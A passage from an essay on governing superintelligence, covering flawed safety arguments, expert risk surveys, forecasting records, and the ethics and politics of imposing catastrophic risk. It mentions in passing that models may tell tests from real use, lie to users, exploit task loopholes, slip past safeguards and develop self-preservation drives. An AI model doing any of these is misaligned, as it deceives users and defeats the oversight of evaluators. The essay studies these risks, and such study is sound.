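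P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The first term is the risk if the argument holds, multiplied by the chance that it does. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance of that. Suppose the stated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

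or about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Making the stated risk even smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same invented figures for a flaw, the total would still be one in 100,000.

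A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Unlike a list of famous mistakes, these figures take into account the cases in which nothing went wrong. They are only a rough guide, because a safety report on a possible catastrophe should get more checking than an ordinary paper.

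An argument can fail at three levels. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactivity and arrived at 20 to 40 million years. The theory may be sound but the model built from it may omit something, as with lithium-7. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. To find the probability that the whole argument is sound, we multiply the probabilities that each part is sound, so a long argument can be fragile even if every step looks safe. One estimate of the risk from an American particle collider, less than two in a billion per year, took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the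 stated risk.

That collider's safety case did contain a flaw. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark, now president of the Future of Life Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would always find that their own planet had survived, even in a universe where such disasters were common. They repaired the argument using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the danger is real.

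One objection is that following the formula would mean never doing anything, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take a stated risk of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the true risk is one in a million. The overall risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated one.

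A harder problem is that the answer depends on P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument fails, which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. The 1% above is invented. Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. Many physicists would reply that even if one argument about black holes were wrong, the experiment would most likely still be harmless.

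That reply is much less convincing for superintelligence. People who fear it think disaster is likely unless someone finds a way to prevent it, so in their view a failed safety argument would leave a very high risk. If that risk is 50% and the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, the total risk is one in 2,000, however small the estimate in the safety report. Safety arguments in an immature field may also be flawed much more often. If the chance of a flaw were 10%, the total risk would be about 5%.

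The formula matters less for the estimates that experts give now. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers NASA overruled before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, and observes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. A small correction for error makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk at 10%. It becomes important once there is a scientific consensus that the risk is negligible, which is roughly what the first condition of the two-condition test requires.

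The most effective way to shrink the second term is to add a second, independent safety argument. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million. If the risk is 1% when both fail and one in a billion otherwise, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But a one in 10,000 chance that a single shared mistake invalidates both arguments raises the total to about one in a million. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations, that separate theories and models be used to estimate the same risk, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it neutrally.

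## What do AI experts agree on, and who counts as one?

Checking a safety argument or looking for flaws in it takes qualified people. In AI, it is unclear who is qualified, and estimates of the danger vary widely depending on who is surveyed and how the question is worded.

For several years people mostly quoted a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One version of its question asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded version to a Harvard audience before an event, and the mean was 50.5%. That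 audience had chosen to come, and most surveys of experts have a milder form of this self-selection problem, because most of the people invited don't answer.

### The newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

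In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median forecast for the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figures rise to 1% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said the risk increases because faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

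A second survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (20%) took part. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI that pursues goals of its own, and experts rated only those they knew about. For 18 of the 24, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 10% or more if nobody takes new precautions. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons. It fell to 12% assuming governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

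| Survey | What counts | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |

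The Delphi experts gave much higher odds of catastrophe than the institute's panel, but much of the gap comes from how the two surveys define the word. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe only in the Delphi survey. The institute also asked its panel about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, which is close to the Delphi figures. The comparison is rough, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, but it suggests that the two groups disagree less about the risks than their headline figures imply.

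Members of each group also disagree with one another. Saeri and colleagues found that most experts expected substantial harm but differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%.

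The wording of a question can mislead the people who run a survey as well as those who read it. When the institute launched its panel, it asked what share of the panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of each outcome. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for "rapid" while believing the chance was zero. A blogger called titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

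### How fast, and to what end?

The panel's experts expect slower progress than the companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined as a commercial system that can beat a very good professional (better than 90% of colleagues) at nearly all the useful tasks of every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance before 2039 and 25% after 2065. Without that condition, the chance is roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

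The same experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering about as much as electricity by 2040, and another 35% chance of mattering more than that, like agriculture or even the rise of humans. So they thought something close to transformative AI was more likely than not. Experts who had also answered the question nine months earlier gave slightly higher estimates this time.

A month after asking about catastrophes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about benefits. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. Life expectancy in the United States would reach 95 years by 2100 with rapid progress, instead of 85 (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). Experts also expect rapid progress to increase the risk of catastrophe fivefold.

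### Tools and agents

In early 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported the answers of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 Severin Field had emailed. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that someone could always turn off a badly behaved one, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation.

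Agreement depended on how general the statement was. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Thirty-five percent said people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Respondents also disagreed about when anyone should build AGI.

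Field suspects that many skeptics don't know the arguments. He asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The idea is basic to the case for worrying about AI, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

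The evidence for his explanation is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field randomly assigned his respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news story, and none clearly changed anyone's views. A few pages may be too little to teach a new argument. Still, if ignorance were the main obstacle to agreement, the warnings would probably have changed some views.

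### How well have experts predicted AI?

In 2022 the organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. A common way to score a forecast of an event that happened is to square the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening, so a perfect score is zero and a forecast of 50% earns 0.25. The experts scored 0.914² ≈ 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.977² ≈ 0.95.

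The forecasters also underestimated AI progress on three other questions. One such miss would prove little, because events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Across the four questions, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were, and they expected hydrogen to be cheaper than it was.

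Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast was that the best AI would solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In April 2026 the institute's panel began predicting the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI would be able to finish with an 80% chance of success by the end of the year. The median expert prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

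The rules for resolving a forecasting question can make a poor forecast look worse or better than it was. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. One of those problems is the Riemann hypothesis, and in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. However, the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had noticed the rule and still said 40%, largely because Demis Hassabis had said that his company might be close. Mayland thought some of the others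 might have given lower estimates because of the rule, in which case their 20% partly reflected how long they expected official recognition to take.

The people who predicted AI best in the short run disagree about the long run, so outsiders can't use short-run accuracy to decide whom to trust. When the institute scored the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy, as one would expect from Condorcet's theorem, but it didn't correct the forecasts on the AI questions, where most people had made the same mistake.

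### Speaking for the field

The International AI Safety Report is meant to do for AI what the UN's climate panel does for the climate. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments have named people to its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It covers harms ranging from biased algorithms to loss of human control but doesn't recommend policies. Its writers decide what it says, whereas governments approve the summaries of the climate reports line by line.

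Where experts disagree, the report sets out the range of opinion. The 2025 edition said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That description is fair, but it doesn't tell a government how many experts hold each view or whose evidence is better. The 2026 edition warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may fail to reveal a dangerous ability. A future consensus based on such tests could therefore be mistaken.

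The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. These rules come close to Boaz Miller's requirement that a consensus come from a socially diverse group. The panel's annual report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Neither body, then, has a mandate to declare a superintelligence safe enough to build, because deciding how safe is enough is a policy judgment.

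An open letter shows what its signatories agree on, but not their reasons for signing. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have now signed the July 2026 appeal for the means to pace AI development. They agree that those means should exist, though Dean Ball signed while unsure whether anyone would ever need them. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns against. The signatories include Max Tegmark, who wants a ban on superintelligence, Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed fears of it, and some people who want AI to advance faster. They agree about one company, but their signatures shouldn't be read as a joint estimate of the danger from AI.

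### Which experts?

Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job, such as AI research, policy or risk management, or with three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. AI Impacts chose people who had published in machine learning. These criteria lead to different groups of experts. Someone who invents a faster way to train models would qualify for the AI Impacts survey but perhaps not for the other, and the reverse is true of a lawyer who studies liability for AI accidents.

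The kinds of knowledge overlapped little among Field's respondents. The academics knew standard machine learning well, but 70% of them had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The safety researchers knew the safety concepts but were somewhat weaker on advanced machine learning. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, as observing that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". Likewise, someone who finds security holes may know little about how to build the software.

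Much of the risk also depends on things that neither group studies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the *Challenger* disaster and found that NASA's engineers had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights, and that it seemed more normal each time the shuttle came back. Someone who knows that history would ask how an AI company would respond to a third minor escape after the first two did no harm. An economist would ask whether a company can afford to stop, and a scholar of institutions would ask who could force it to stop.

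The Delphi experts rated competition between developers as one of the most severe risks, and put the chance that it leads to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6%. So even if alignment researchers agreed that some method works, that would leave open whether a company in a hurry would use it properly.

### Interests on every side

Conflicts of interest are easy to find. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. While the terms were in force, former employees' silence was not good evidence that they were content. The Delphi experts held the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for preventing harm, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down bears the disadvantage alone while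 everyone shares the benefit.

Field's data don't fit well with the expectation that people in industry play down the danger and university researchers worry more. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics a similar 3.27. Safety researchers averaged much lower, at 1.57. Industry respondents were also the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work wastes time. These comparisons rest on very few people. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which implies that only seven of them answered, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the fellowship program that funded it.

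Company leaders don't consistently play down the danger either. Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%, well above the median of 5% in the 2023 survey. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite his figure to support a halt. Amodei has drawn a different conclusion and kept building. A financial interest may affect an expert's view of whether a risk is worth taking more than it affects their estimate of the risk's size, and surveys that ask only for probabilities would miss that.

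Insiders can reply that their critics have interests too. A safety researcher's grants and reputation depend on the problem being serious. People who fear AI are also probably more likely to volunteer for a survey about its risks, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge about their own survey. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. An employee who has watched a model fail during training knows more about that failure than a professor who reads the company's summary.

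The objection about access is a good reason to give outsiders access, but not to let insiders decide alone. Experts' interests are also less dangerous when they conflict than when they align. Miller's condition of social variety would therefore require people with shares in AI companies, people with careers in AI safety and people with neither to examine the same models.

### A consensus about what?

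The experts in these surveys agree most firmly about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus only where at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly at the median. For most of the risks, the experts reached consensus by that standard that the developers of general-purpose AI have a high or primary responsibility to act. Yet Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, so the experts agree most on a question where their technical knowledge gives them the least special authority.

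Their forecasts are also about how things will probably go, given whatever precautions people happen to take. To reach a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely", experts would need to consider a particular way of building it, knowing what kind of system it was, how its developers would keep it under control, and what would make them stop. The Delphi survey left "pragmatic" precautions undefined, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ones, so two people who both said 12% might have been assessing different plans.

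They would also have to agree that the plan works for a machine more capable than any they have tested. Scher and colleagues think the field is nowhere near that, and point to easier problems it has not solved. Users can still find wording that gets around the safeguards developers use to stop models from giving certain answers. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. These may be the ordinary faults of a young technology, which steady improvement will fix, but that is a prediction, and the first condition requires experts to agree that the problems have already been solved.

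The remaining gap depends on how much risk counts as safe. If the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress at 10%, at least half of the experts put it at 10% or more. Suppose a society would accept a 1% chance and, using Peter Vickers's standard, required 95% of experts to agree that the chance was no higher. All but the most worried 5% would then have to put it at 1% or less. A fall in the median from 10% to 1% would not be enough, because up to half of the experts could still be above the limit.

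## Why should people without expertise have a say at all?

People have to choose what risk of catastrophe from AI to accept, because no discovery about AI could establish that a 1% chance is acceptable and a 10% chance is not. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that scientists make similar choices in their technical work whenever they decide that the evidence for a claim is good enough.

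### How much evidence is enough?

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would require much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that their bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

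The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. If a project is worthwhile only when its chance of failure is below *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure, then this threshold also sets how strong the evidence of safety must be. Someone for whom *L* is nine times *G* needs to be at least 90% confident that the project is safe, and someone for whom *L* is 99 times *G* needs to be 99% confident. A report that puts the risk at 5% should persuade the first to go ahead and the second to refuse. More research might move the estimate, but they will still disagree as long as it stays between 1% and 10%.

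One reply is that scientists should report the 5% and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is, and so has still made a value judgment. That doesn't follow, because a person can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because they have to put their beliefs into a form that others can use. An adviser who must choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" has to consider which misunderstanding would do more harm.

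Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that inductive risk also arises at earlier stages of research, where policymakers never see it. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the exposed and unexposed groups counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors. Researchers must also judge the raw data, and pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many tumors the slides showed.

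Researchers who test AI models make the same kind of choice when they decide how many evasive answers count as deception. A government that receives only the final estimate can't undo that choice. Ernan McMullin, another philosopher, thought the people who apply science should weigh the consequences of error, but scientists needn't. Douglas replies that others act on what scientists tell them, so scientists share responsibility for harm they could have foreseen.

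The argument from inductive risk shows that somebody's values must enter the decision, but not that they should be the public's. A government could ask a committee of ethicists to set the limit. It could also survey people about how much they fear a catastrophe or want a cure, and then decide without them, so giving the public power requires a separate argument.

### Imposing a risk on other people

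A climber is entitled to accept a 5% chance of dying on a mountain, but not to impose the same risk on everyone in the valley. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning has trouble accounting for this difference. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good they do, doesn't distinguish morally between taking a risk for some benefit and imposing it on someone else for the same benefit.

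Imagine 100 people and a project with a 10% chance of failure. Success brings one of them 1,000 units of benefit and each of the others 1 unit. Failure costs everyone 10. The expected total is

0.9 × 1,099 − 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ 889,

so the project looks excellent. But each of the 99 can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, a small loss. If the one who gains most also does the calculation, the others have good reason to object.

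Moral theories based on individual rights can explain the objection, but they would also forbid too much. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. Every driver might kill a pedestrian, so a right not to face any risk without consenting to it would rule out driving and almost everything else. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), a survey of the literature.

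Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions to the paralysis problem. The first is that imposing a risk violates rights only above some threshold, but Holm thinks nobody has adequately explained where that threshold lies. The second is that people may impose risks if they compensate those whose rights they infringe. Holm sees practical problems with this even in everyday cases. After extinction, compensation would be impossible because nobody would be left to give or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests instead that it is wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, insists that the rights of those who impose risks also count, since a rule that protected pedestrians completely would leave nobody free to drive.

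The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more workable test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). People may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes, because a pedestrian endangered by other people's cars also benefits from ambulances and groceries brought by road, and may drive herself. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000. A project with a 5% chance of killing everyone would impose about 350 times that annual risk, so it would need a very large benefit to pass.

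If superintelligence cured most diseases and its owners shared the cures, it could work to nearly everyone's advantage, and Hansson's test might then permit building it without a vote. But whether the bargain is good for a particular person depends on her own *G* and *L*. Whether the cures will be shared depends on promises that nobody can yet enforce, so people who have to rely on those promises have reason to want some power over those who make them.

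Consent in the medical sense, where every exposed person must agree, is impossible here because one refusal among eight billion people would stop the project. A majority vote would not provide it either. If 60% of the world's people approved, more than three billion would still face the risk against their will. A vote would, however, give those people an equal part in a decision that must be the same for everybody, which is much more than they get when a company decides.

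### Who counts as affected?

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends in turn on who gets to decide. To avoid this circularity, he includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Taken seriously, the principle would then give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

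If everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, then the whole world should have a say in whether to build superintelligence, because it could kill everyone. The same principle would be absurd for most decisions, since a company can't consult the whole planet before it changes a spam filter. A rival principle includes only the people bound by a law, so Americans alone would decide whether American companies may build superintelligence. That is easier to organize, but it excludes most of the people who might die.

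Affected people could have a say and still have little power. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, argue that communities should help set the level of acceptable risk, and they use Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation to show how little some consultations offer. On the lowest rungs, officials manipulate people or try to "cure" them of their views. Higher up, officials inform and consult people but keep the power, which Arnstein called tokenism. At the top, citizens control the decision. If a company collected comments on its safety policy and then decided alone, the consultation would be tokenism at best.

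No procedure can ask people who are not yet born for their consent. If a superintelligence killed everyone next year, later generations would never exist, so it is hard to say that anyone had wronged them by taking the risk without their permission. The argument from consent is stronger if humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, because later generations would then live with a choice they had no part in. Present voters would have decided for them, much as experts might decide for present voters. So even a worldwide referendum would involve some guardianship, and its supporters need a reason, such as a duty of trusteeship, why voters should consider more than their own interests.

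### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a similar problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Nuclear strategy was secret and hard to understand, a mistake could kill millions, and Americans had in practice left most decisions to a small number of officials and specialists. Dahl used the term *guardianship* for rule by those who know best, an idea that goes back to Plato.

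Guardians would need technical knowledge, knowledge of which ends are worth pursuing, and the reliability to pursue those ends even against their own interests. An engineer who understands a missile's guidance system has no special insight into whether it is right to threaten a city. Even experts' technical knowledge of nuclear war was weaker than it looked, because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarizes Dahl's wider critique as the claim that no identifiable group has shown the competence that guardianship requires.

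Dahl's critics can point out that democracies rely on experts all the time. Central banks set interest rates, and few people want a referendum on each change. Rost explains that this is usually compatible with democracy because a legislature can watch what the experts do, judge the results and take the power back. A decision to build superintelligence may allow none of that. If it went badly enough, there would be no later election to dismiss the people responsible, so the usual reason for accepting delegation doesn't apply.

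The philosopher David Estlund would object to rule by experts even if they were reliably right. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines asking them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the inference that people who know more therefore have a right to rule. A neighbor who knows more about nutrition than you do may give you advice, but his knowledge doesn't give him the right to decide what you eat.

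Estlund's question applies to majorities too. When voters ban a technology, they overrule a dying patient who would gladly have taken the risk, and he can ask what makes them boss. Estlund answers that political authority must be justifiable to every reasonable person, and that an equal vote is easier to justify than rule by a group chosen for its wisdom. Whoever chose the group would use some test, such as education, and the people who passed might share a bias that the test didn't detect. If AI researchers ruled, the biases could include those of an industry concentrated in a few rich places. Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough. He also requires democratic procedures to do better than chance, since otherwise people could decide by tossing a coin.

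Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, adds that rule by the knowledgeable would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. That seems a real loss, but a small one compared with a risk of extinction. If experts were much better at avoiding extinction, most people would probably accept that loss.

### The right to a competent decision

Jason Brennan makes the best-known case for *epistocracy*, in which people with more political knowledge have more political power. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignore the evidence or convict a man because they dislike his religion, they wrong him, even if he is guilty. Voters also make decisions that other people must live with, so Brennan argues that people have a right not to have their lives seriously affected by incompetent political decisions. On this view, letting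 an uninformed public decide whether to build superintelligence could violate the rights of everyone affected.

Brennan thinks voters are uninformed because they have little reason to learn, not because they are stupid. By one well-known estimate, the average American voter in 2008 had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. If the better result were worth $10,000 to her, her vote would be worth $10,000 / 60,000,000, or about $0.00017, to her, which is too little to justify spending an evening reading about alignment.

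The calculation changes if a voter cares about other people. If the better result were worth $10,000 to each of 300 million Americans, her vote would be worth about $50,000 to the country. So an unselfish voter has a good reason to study the issue if she can work out which result is better. That is hard to do for superintelligence, because experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

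The same condition weakens the case for epistocracy. Brennan's principle concerns political decisions, but the reason behind it applies to anyone who can change other people's lives without asking them, including the head of an AI laboratory. If researchers don't yet understand what they are building, they can't claim that their competence gives them the right to decide. An epistocrat who accepted that would have to conclude that nobody should build superintelligence for now. Hélène Landemore, whose work Rost describes, argues that a varied group can reach better answers by deliberating than individual experts can. This is plausible for questions about how institutions and ordinary people will behave, but less so for whether a particular training method works.

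Brennan has also proposed a way to keep universal voting. Everyone votes and takes a short test of basic facts, and statisticians then estimate how the same population, with the same mix of ages and incomes, would have voted if everyone had passed. The method could correct for simple mistakes, such as not knowing which country makes the best chips. But the test can only cover questions with known answers, and nobody knows whether superintelligence will obey its makers.

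In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He argues that these calls rest on a misunderstanding of when a decision needs democratic approval, and that they duplicate existing regulation. He adds that participation takes time and money, and so creates new injustices, and that participants may overlook moral problems that don't concern them. His last objection is that taking part in decisions about software is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt these calls.

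These objections are convincing for a hospital's scheduling system, where patients have little reason to spend time in meetings. The first two are much weaker for superintelligence. A company that exposes everyone to a risk of death exercises a kind of power over them that the maker of a scheduling system doesn't, and no existing law requires the company to get anyone's approval. The objection about moral oversights still matters, since voters might well overlook foreigners and future generations. Himmelreich wants to make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, and says the question is less whether to democratize AI than how. He would prefer a regulator that answers to elected politicians to a series of referendums.

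*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) warns against eight common arguments for skepticism, though it allows that democratization may have real drawbacks. In a piece for Publix, Annette Zimmermann responds to the popular argument that the public should let large technology companies proceed because only they have the knowledge and speed to win a race against undemocratic rivals. She replies that anyone who cares about democratic legitimacy must also ask how citizens can gain more direct control. The companies do have the knowledge, but concluding from this that they should decide is Estlund's fallacy again, unless the race is so urgent that asking the public would mean losing it. Whether it is that urgent is a factual question, and the companies have an interest in exaggerating the urgency.

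### What would an informed public choose?

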